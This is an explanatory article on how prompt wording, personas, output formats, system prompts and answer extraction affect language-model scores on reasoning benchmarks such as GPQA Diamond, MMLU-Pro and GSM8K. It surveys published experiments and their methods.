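# Prompt sensitivity of large language models on reasoning benchmarks: personas, output formats and absent system prompts

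## What a prompt contains and how a benchmark scores the answer

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. To compare models, developers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage of correct answers. That percentage depends on both the model and the text that the evaluator puts around each question. This dependence on the surrounding text is usually called prompt sensitivity.

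The text around a question can differ in the wording of an instruction, or more drastically. One evaluator may assign the model an identity such as "You are a physics expert", another may require the answer in a data format such as JSON, and a third may send the question with no introduction. On reasoning benchmarks, where a typical question takes several steps to solve, such a change might alter the model's reasoning, or it might only cause the program that extracts the answer to misread it. Either can lower the score, so it helps to know every step between the question and the score.

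### One question from dataset to score

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a documentation page in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library, includes one of its physics questions. In the question, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must choose the energy difference that would let an experimenter tell the two levels apart: (A) 10⁻⁴, (B) 10⁻¹¹, (C) 10⁻⁸ or (D) 10⁻⁹ electronvolts. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only option A is larger, so the correct answer is A.

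The letter of the correct answer depends only on the order in which the evaluator lists the options. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested twelve models on GPQA Diamond, shuffling each question's options once and using the same order for every model. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models, describes a method that takes more computation, in which each question is asked ten times with different orders and the results are averaged. Skipping the shuffle can invalidate a test. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 selected questions, so a model that always wrote "A" would have scored 100%.

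Next, the evaluator's program packs the question into messages. The user message holds the question, the options and usually an instruction about the form of the answer. A system prompt with general instructions from the developer or evaluator may come before it. A chat template, which is a formatting rule that ships with the model, joins the messages into one string before the model receives them. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives an example with, in order, a marker that opens the system text, the text itself, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the string from that last marker, and Hugging Face stresses that chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens.

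A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the sampling software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$, they have about 69% and 31% at $T = 0.5$. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely token every time, a method called greedy decoding. The software adds the chosen token to the string, and the model computes the next one. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches the limit on output tokens.

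A change in the prompt shifts the token probabilities from the first token on, and one different token early in a response can change everything after it. With a temperature above 0, the same prompt can also produce different answers on two runs, so evaluators repeat the questions. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) uses a temperature of 1.0 for GPQA Diamond and averages eight responses per question. Inspect Evals runs the benchmark four times by default.

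The model responds in prose, perhaps with a paragraph on lifetimes and energies followed by the line "Answer: A". Answer extraction is the step in which a rule or another model finds the "A". Strict rules accept only one form. Epoch AI, a research group, gives no credit for a GPQA Diamond response that isn't in the required form, so a model with bad formatting can score below random guessing. The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes a more lenient parser, which tries a list of patterns in order ("answer is (X)", a letter in parentheses, "option X" and so on). Manik and Wang score responses with a strict parser and use a lenient one only to diagnose why a response failed. That seems the cleanest arrangement, because it shows how much of a low score comes from wrong answers and how much from answers the strict parser couldn't read.

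Some responses are truncated, meaning they are cut off at the token limit, before they reach an answer line. In *The Metanym Game*, truncation under an initial limit of 2,048 tokens left 103 of the 198 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro without a readable answer, and the scorer counted all of them as wrong. The evaluators raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and asked those questions again, after which 13 still had no readable answer. Truncation can bias a comparison of prompts, because a prompt that leads to longer responses hits the limit more often and looks worse, even if the reasoning is just as good.

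The scorer compares the extracted letter with the key, records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and averages these scores over the questions. With 198 questions, each one is worth about half a percentage point.

An evaluator can also skip the written response, compare the model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", and take the highest as its answer. According to Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, this is the standard method during pretraining, when models often cannot yet answer in a clean format. Written responses have been standard for finished models since about 2024. A prompt can affect the answer far less when the evaluator only compares probabilities, because there are no written steps for it to change.

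### Four prompt conditions

A prompt condition is one complete version of the text around the questions. Here is the quantum-state question under four of them.

| Prompt condition | System prompt | User message |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | None | Question, four options, instruction to end with "Answer:" and a letter |
| Default system prompt | "You are a helpful assistant.", which the chat template inserts | Same as the bare question |
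| Expert persona | "You are a physics expert." | Same as the bare question |
| JSON request | None | Question, four options, instruction to return a JSON object with the fields "reasoning" and "answer" |

The physics and the answer key are the same in every row. Even the bare question includes an instruction about the answer line, because without one the parser could not reliably find the answer. The JSON request changes both the form in which the model must write and the rule that extracts the answer, so a drop in score under that condition has at least two possible causes. Constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format, would add another.

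"No system prompt" also covers more cases than the table suggests. If the evaluator omits the system message, some chat templates insert default text, and an empty system message is a different input again. Published scores mix these cases. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a library the company released to make its reported scores transparent, lists the system message next to each result. The GPT-4 models get "You are a helpful assistant", and the o-series reasoning models, which accept no system prompt, get none. *Beyond Prompt Count* prints a GPQA Diamond template with only a user message. The *chat templates* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, treats the system instruction, the layout of the question and the chat template as separate settings, so two evaluators can agree on one and differ on the others without noticing.

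### Examples, written steps and reasoning mode

Early language models were not trained to follow instructions, so they might continue a bare question with more questions. Evaluators therefore put solved examples before the question so that the model would continue the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting, and "5-shot" means five examples. Lambert gives 5-shot MMLU and 8-shot GSM8K as the standard tests of that period. Models trained to follow instructions no longer needed the examples, and by early 2025, in his account, nearly everyone tested finished models with none, or "zero-shot". OpenAI similarly regards both few-shot prompts and personas (role-playing prompts) as carry-overs from older models, and prefers simple instructions because they are closer to realistic use.

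Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before the answer, either through examples that show such steps or through a phrase like "Let's think step by step". Each written step becomes part of the string from which the model computes the next token, so a model that has already written "the blur is about 7 × 10⁻⁷" is in a better position to choose a letter than one that must choose immediately. Inspect Evals has a setting for chain-of-thought prompting, and when it is off, the response must contain only the answer line.

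A prompt labelled "chain of thought" does not always let the model write out its reasoning. In Manik and Wang's main multiple-choice tests, the chain-of-thought template ends with the usual step-by-step phrase, but it is followed by rules that require a single capital letter and forbid any explanation. Manik and Wang say that these conditions do not test free written reasoning, and they ran a separate version that allows up to four short steps.

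Reasoning mode is a setting rather than a phrase in the prompt. In this mode, the model writes a separate reasoning trace, often long and often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), a study of structured output, describes the trace as a scratchpad. This matters for prompt sensitivity because a format rule applies to the visible answer, and the model has already done much of its reasoning by then. A model with reasoning mode off will still write out steps if the prompt requests them. Reasoning mode also affects the choice of temperature. Lambert notes that reasoning models need a temperature above 0 for their best scores, and that Qwen warns users against greedy decoding in its documentation.

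### The benchmarks that recur

| Benchmark | Size | Answer | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | One of 4 letters | 25% |
| MMLU | About 14,000 questions | One of 4 letters | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 questions | One of up to 10 letters | About 10% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 test problems | A number | Near 0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems | A number or expression | Near 0 |
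| AIME | 30 problems a year | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 puzzles | A completed grid | About 2% |

GPQA Diamond comes from a larger set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question entered the Diamond subset only if both expert annotators answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got it wrong. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists the benchmark as archived because scores have saturated. The best result on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers. A better prompt can therefore barely raise a frontier model's score, though a worse one can still lower it.

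MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects and mainly tests knowledge. Its successor, *MMLU-Pro* (2024), has up to ten answer options per question and harder problems, and models need chain-of-thought prompting to do well on them. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that MMLU-Pro's creators also filtered out overly simple factual questions. MMLU-Pro's main advantage for prompt experiments is its size. With 12,032 questions, one answer changes the score by less than 0.01 percentage points.

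GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH-500 of competition problems, and AIME of problems from the two papers set each year for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A model is very unlikely to guess the right answer on any of them, but extracting its answer is harder than on multiple-choice questions, since "1/2", "0.5" and a typeset fraction are all the same answer. Lee and colleagues found that software for comparing expressions still missed correct answers in MATH-500 responses, and used a second language model to compare them instead. AIME has far fewer questions than MMLU-Pro. One problem out of 30 is worth more than three points, so evaluators often average many runs, and *Beyond Prompt Count* averages 16.

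ZebraLogic (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) is a set of logic-grid puzzles. A puzzle has $N$ houses and $M$ attributes, such as the owner's name or favourite drink, and only one of the $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements fits the clues. The smallest puzzles have 4 possible arrangements, while a grid of three houses and four attributes has 1,296. The model gets credit only if every cell is right. The original prompt includes one worked example and requires the reasoning and solution in JSON, so the standard condition already uses structured output. Lee and colleagues used a different version, with 500 puzzles written as multiple-choice questions. Each question has two to six options, so a random guess has a 17% to 50% chance of being right, depending on the puzzle. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

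### Three meanings of prompt sensitivity

The phrase "sensitive to the prompt" can refer to a change in average accuracy, in individual answers, or in the ranking of models. A prompt can cause one of these changes without causing the others. In this invented example, a model answers ten questions under two prompt conditions.

| Question | Key | Bare question | Expert persona | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
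| 1 | A | A | A | 0 |
| 2 | C | C | C | 0 |
| 3 | B | B | B | 0 |
| 4 | D | D | D | 0 |
| 5 | A | A | A | 0 |
| 6 | B | B | D | −1 |
| 7 | C | C | A | −1 |
| 8 | D | B | D | +1 |
| 9 | B | A | B | +1 |
| 10 | A | C | D | 0 |

Accuracy is 70% in both columns, so the benchmark score doesn't show that the persona changed the results on questions 6 to 9. These questions are discordant, meaning the model got each of them right under one condition and wrong under the other. With the persona, two answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

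Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give formulas that keep the two quantities apart. They study irrelevant text placed before a question, but the same definitions work for any change of prompt. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's probability of answering question $i$ correctly. Then the average change and the instability over $N$ questions are

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

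If we treat each answer in the table as certain, the average change is 0 and the instability is 0.4. At a temperature above 0, some of that instability would appear even if the prompt stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate how much instability arises between repeated runs of one prompt and subtract it.

On question 10, the letter changed from C to D, but both are wrong, so counting changed letters gives five flips and counting changed scores gives four. Having few flips also doesn't mean the answers are correct because, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out, a question never flips if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

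Changing the prompt can affect models' scores and their ranking differently. If one model falls from 80% to 75% under a new prompt and its rival falls from 78% to 73%, both lose five points but their order stays the same. If the first falls from 80% to 79% while the rival rises from 79% to 80%, each score changes by only one point but the order reverses. *State of What Art?* (2024) treats absolute scores and relative rankings separately. It recommends averaging over many prompts for a developer who wants to know how robust a model is. For someone choosing a model for one application, it recommends comparing each candidate under its own best prompt, since that is the prompt they would end up using.

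## Experiments that reword the same question

Studies of reworded prompts have found anything from a 61-point gain to no detectable change. The largest effects appear in older models, and many are gaps between the best and worst wordings in a long list. Some also result from how the answers were graded.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. They then sent the whole text back to the model with a closing cue, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that followed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

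The control prompt went straight to the closing cue, so the model had to produce a number without any written working. The extra sentence changed what the model wrote before it answered, which few rewordings do. Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 different sentences on MultiArith, including these:

| Added sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
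| "Let's be realistic and think step by step." | 70.8% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| None | 17.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5% |

The four sentences that ask for steps differed by about 8 points in accuracy, and all beat the control by more than 50. So the exact phrasing mattered, but much less than getting the model to write steps at all. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, asking for steps lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Small models also did not benefit.

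One control result probably has little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% with one closing cue and 54.3% with "The answer is". Random guessing would score about 50%, so under the first cue the model probably wrote answers that the extraction rule couldn't parse as yes or no.

### Separators, capitals and spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of few-shot prompts but not the wording. They divided each prompt into fields, each with a label ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and text. They could vary the label's capitalization, the separator, the spacing between fields, or the numbering style of lists. They kept the solved examples and their order fixed. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the largest gap they highlight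 between two formats was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

In one task with four categories, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, well above 4.3%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. Unreadable answers can't explain the low score, because the scorer compared the probabilities of the valid labels.

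Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 responses per task. Sclar and colleagues used a cheaper search, called Thompson sampling, which spends most of its budget on the formats that look most extreme so far. For each format $i$ the program counts the questions tried, $N_i$, and the correct answers, $S_i$. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a plausible accuracy for every format from the distribution $\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a guess made before any testing.
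2. Take the format with the highest draw and test it on a small batch of new questions, for example 20.
3. Update that format's counts.

A format with 18 correct answers out of 20 will usually get a higher draw than one with 10 out of 20, so the program tests it further. An untested format has a wide distribution and occasionally gets a high draw, so the program sometimes tests it too. After using half the budget, the program looks for the worst format by testing whichever has the lowest draw, reusing the results it already has. With 51,200 responses, this search came within 1 point of the true gap between the best and worst formats. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats came within 4 points.

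The 76-point gap is an extreme case because it compares the best format with the worst on one of the most sensitive tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between best and worst was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

Even a median gap overstates the effect of an ordinary change, because the distance between best and worst grows with the number of formats. Suppose scores across formats are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two formats picked at random will differ by about 2.3 points on average, the best and worst of ten by about 6, and the best and worst of a hundred by about 10, although the model is equally sensitive in all three cases. The study comes closest to measuring a typical effect when it tests single changes, such as a different separator. Only 11% of these changes moved accuracy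 by 5 points or more when the scorer compared probabilities, while 24% did when it required the response to begin with the expected answer.

BenchDrift, a method from *The Wording Effect* (2026), reports the worst and best accuracy over all validated rewordings alongside the ordinary benchmark score. These figures are clearer than a gap alone, but the worst and best accuracy still depend on how many rewordings the evaluator tries.

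No format was best for every model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) later found the same for whole templates, which are prompts with a slot for the question. The best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets. A format can therefore favour one model over another. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time.

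### When a paraphrase changes the ranking

*State of What Art?* tested rankings on a larger scale. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, human annotators removed the faulty ones, and up to 16 open models answered 100 questions per paraphrase. To measure how well the paraphrases agreed on the order of the models, the study used Kendall's $W$. Each of $m$ paraphrases ranks $n$ models, and each model's ranks are added up. If $V$ is the variance of these $n$ sums, then

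$$W = \frac{V}{V_{\text{same}}}, \qquad V_{\text{same}} = \frac{m^2(n^2-1)}{12}.$$

$V_{\text{same}}$ is the variance the sums would have if every paraphrase gave the same order, in which case $W$ is 1. If two paraphrases rank three models 1-2-3 and 1-3-2, the sums are 2, 5 and 5. Their variance is 2, compared with 2.67 for identical rankings, so $W$ is 0.75.

On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, which includes logical deduction and other reasoning problems, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. The reasoning tasks look more stable, possibly in part because their prompts included an example of the required answer format, which the simple tasks' prompts lacked.

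Individual cases show larger effects. T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase of a BIG-bench Hard task and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This last result is weaker than it sounds, because 175 paraphrases form more than 15,000 pairs, and with only 100 questions per paraphrase, some closely matched models will swap places by chance.

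A model's best and average scores can also differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 17% on average. *State of What Art?* proposes a combined score that multiplies the best result by one minus the gap between best and average. For Falcon this is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

### Estimating scores for many templates

Averaging over many templates takes a lot of compute. On MMLU, 100 templates require about 1.4 million responses per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that collects a small share of these responses and estimates the rest.

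1. **Choose which pairs to test.** The program picks a template with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with one of the least-tested questions that this template has not yet had. This spreads the tests evenly over both.

2. **Score the responses.** $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 otherwise.

3. **Fit a model of the scores.** Each template gets a number $\theta_i$ for how much it helps, and each question a number $\beta_j$ for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is

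$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

In the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for school tests, a $\theta_i$ of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question with $\beta_j = -0.5$ and a 27% chance on one with $\beta_j = 1.5$. The program uses ordinary logistic regression to find the values that make the observed scores most likely, which takes seconds on a laptop.

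4. **Fill in the missing scores.** Let $\mathcal{J}_i$ be the questions tested under template $i$, $J$ the total number of questions, and $\hat p_{ij}$ the fitted probability. The template's estimated accuracy is

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_i} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\notin\mathcal{J}_i}\hat p_{ij}\right).$$

For example, if the model answers 15 of a template's 20 tested questions correctly and the fitted probabilities for the other 80 average 70%, the template's estimated accuracy is (15 + 56)/100, or 71%.

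5. **Read off the distribution.** The program sorts the estimates for all templates. The median describes a typical prompt, the 5th percentile a user who writes poor prompts, and the 95th a skilled prompt writer.

With few responses per template, $\theta_i$ is hard to estimate separately for each one. Other versions of PromptEval therefore calculate it from features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks or a numerical summary of its text, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution over 100 templates using as many responses as two ordinary evaluations need. Estimating the middle of the distribution takes fewer responses than estimating the extremes.

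PromptEval's model assumes that a good template raises the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. A template that helps with physics and hurts with law breaks this assumption. The method is therefore better suited to estimating average scores than to predicting which answers will change.

Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, the gaps between templates were small compared with those on other datasets, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first under every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. A subject has only about 250 questions on average, so changes on individual questions are less likely to cancel out.

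### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

The main objection to this research is that its results reflect the scoring method as well as the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the responses first with the usual automatic rules and then with a second language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer.

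The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the usual rules, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be an error, since 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points.) Older models showed the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, and the average score rose from 37% to 56%.

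For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual rule compared the model's probabilities for the answer options. Some templates numbered the options instead of lettering them, and others told the model to reply with a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows that instruction starts its reply with "I", so its probabilities for the bare options at that point don't reliably show which answer it would give. The second method both had the model write out a response and had a judge read it, so we can't attribute all of the improvement on these benchmarks to more lenient reading.

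MATH, a set of competition problems, gives a cleaner comparison because both methods graded written answers. The average correlation between model rankings from different templates was 0.96, whether the judge or a parser that could recognise equivalent expressions graded the answers. A good parser therefore seems to be enough, at least where answers have a fixed mathematical meaning.

On multiple-choice questions, the judge made the rankings more consistent, but by less than one would expect from the headline figures. In this table, 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template, and 0 means that the rankings under different templates are unrelated.

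| Benchmark | Probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column adds three commercial models. If these are clearly stronger than the open ones, every template will rank them higher, which would raise the correlation. Among the four open models on GPQA Diamond, the correlation is only 0.50, so the choice of template affected their order considerably.

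Some sensitivity also remains in the scores. With the judge, the standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was between 0.5 and 1.1 points for six of the seven models. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the best and worst of 12 templates would differ by about 3 points. For the seventh model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 2.0 points when Gemini itself was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was, so the choice of judge can add variation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, Polo and colleagues found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the order of four similar models for 36% of the templates. This problem is probably smaller on reasoning benchmarks, because matching an answer to a key is less subjective than judging an open-ended reply.

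Individual answers changed more than the averages did. Hua and colleagues had three people grade the responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The researchers treat these figures as evidence of stability, and two randomly chosen templates did agree on at least five questions in six. But Gemma-2's answers to nearly half of the GPQA questions changed between right and wrong at least once, and the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling was not the cause. Better grading removes much of the apparent change in accuracy, but it does not remove these changes in individual answers.

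### Reasoning models and frontier models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of stability in reasoning models. It tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice exam in logic and reading. The study used three prompts: a plain request, an expert persona combined with a prescribed method of reasoning, and a demand for only the answer letter.

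| Model | Plain request | Persona and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference lies within a margin fixed in advance, here 2 points either way. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons. The two small distilled models passed none. Their scores barely changed, but their results were too variable to rule out a difference of 2 points. The frontier models score so close to 100% that no prompt could have helped them much, but a harmful prompt would have visibly lowered their scores.

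A smaller test in the same study shows how a false effect can appear. On one exam of 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% with the plain request and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, and the differences among the three prompts were statistically significant (p = 0.010). On the 1,037 questions, the plain request scored half a point higher than the letter-only prompt.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports much more sensitivity in frontier models. It tests several types of prompt change on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. The table gives the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

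| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 points | 5.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 0.0 points |

Paraphrases did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. Damaged text did more harm, though these figures again describe the worst variant, not a typical one. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues note, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

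The prompts asked for an answer letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. This may be why it lost 5.7 points to paraphrases here but almost nothing to Ku's letter-only prompt, where it could reason before answering. The two tests also differ in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain. Ku found that switching off the reasoning phase lowered frontier models' accuracy by up to 8 points, but did not repeat the three prompts with it off. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, its accuracy improved, but its average loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, so written steps apparently give little protection against typos.

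Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. They ran each test only once, so some models with close scores may have swapped places by chance. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the ranking most, while extra spaces around punctuation mostly preserved it. Manik and Wang also found that the ranking of seven open reasoning models changed between direct questions, step-by-step prompts and worked examples.

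Rewording the problem itself, not just the instruction, gives similar results. *CombEval* (2026) compared computer-generated wordings of counting problems with natural rewrites that a solver had checked for equivalence. Every model had about the same accuracy on both versions, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved some problems in one wording but not the other. The strongest models were more consistent. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried five paraphrases of the system prompt on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and found only modest changes in accuracy on MATH-500.

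### Deep breaths, threats, tips and tone

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to search for instructions automatically. They showed the model earlier instructions with their scores and had it write new ones, which they tested and added to the list. The search produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" when PaLM 2-L-IT wrote the candidates, and an instruction beginning "A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach" when GPT-3.5 did. Both were selected from many candidates for their high scores, so those scores need confirming on new questions. Both instructions also ask for methodical work as well as setting a mood.

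Hua and colleagues included similar phrases in their test on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. One template included the instruction to "take a thoughtful pause", and another to "channel your inner detective". Accuracy varied little between the 12 templates. SimpleQA mostly tests recall, so these results are weak evidence of how such phrases affect long calculations.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested threats and bribes more directly on difficult academic benchmarks and found no meaningful effect on overall performance. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, lists several of the prompts, including "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and "This is very important to my career!" Another told the model it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and promised it a billion dollars, combining a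 persona with a tip. Performance on some individual questions changed dramatically between prompts, but Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

Studies disagree on how politeness affects accuracy. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that ChatGPT-4o scored 80.8% on the very polite versions and 84.8% on the very rude ones. An earlier study in English, Chinese and Japanese found that rude prompts generally lowered accuracy and that the best level of politeness varied by language (summarised in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, 2025). A change in the models might explain the different results. But the 4-point gap in the newer study amounts to only two questions out of 50, and repeating the same 50 can't show whether rudeness would help on others.

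## Experiments that assign a persona

Guides to prompt writing often recommend giving the model a role that suits the task, such as "You are an expert in math". A persona like this could help in a way that threats and politeness probably can't. A language model learns from text by both good and bad writers, so putting "You are a lawyer" before a legal question may lead it to use the terms and arguments that lawyers use, and so to reach the right answer. The persona adds no legal knowledge, so it can only draw out what the model has already learned, and it can't help a model that uses all its relevant knowledge by default.

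### Early results and their missing controls

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. The personas included doctors, software developers and, for a coin-flipping task, a coin. Fifteen of the papers tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the version. Some did not include a persona-free control prompt, and one used a stronger model to process the persona's responses, which made its comparison unfair.

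These gaps weaken even the encouraging results. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, cites a 2023 study by Salewski and colleagues in which personas from a question's own field did better than personas from other fields. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues list that study among those with no persona-free control, so it is unclear whether the matching personas helped or the mismatched ones did harm. Kassis also cites work by Xu and colleagues (2023), who found that detailed descriptions of an expert improved the quality of answers. But another model rated the quality, and its ratings may have favored an expert tone.

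*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a case where a model's ratings of its own answers disagreed with an independent judge's. When Mistral-7B rated its own answers, it preferred the ones it had written as a mathematician in 68% of cases. The independent judge gave the same persona a math score of 6.10 out of 10, compared with 9.05 without it. Scoring against an answer key avoids this problem on reasoning benchmarks.

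### 162 roles on MMLU

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran a much larger test with a proper control. They collected 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Nine open models answered 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a fireman"), while the control prompt contained only the question. The November 2024 version of the paper includes models from that year, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

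None of the 162 roles significantly raised accuracy across the models. Some lowered it for particular models, as "ecologist" did for Mistral-7B. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller Llama-3 model, while no role had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

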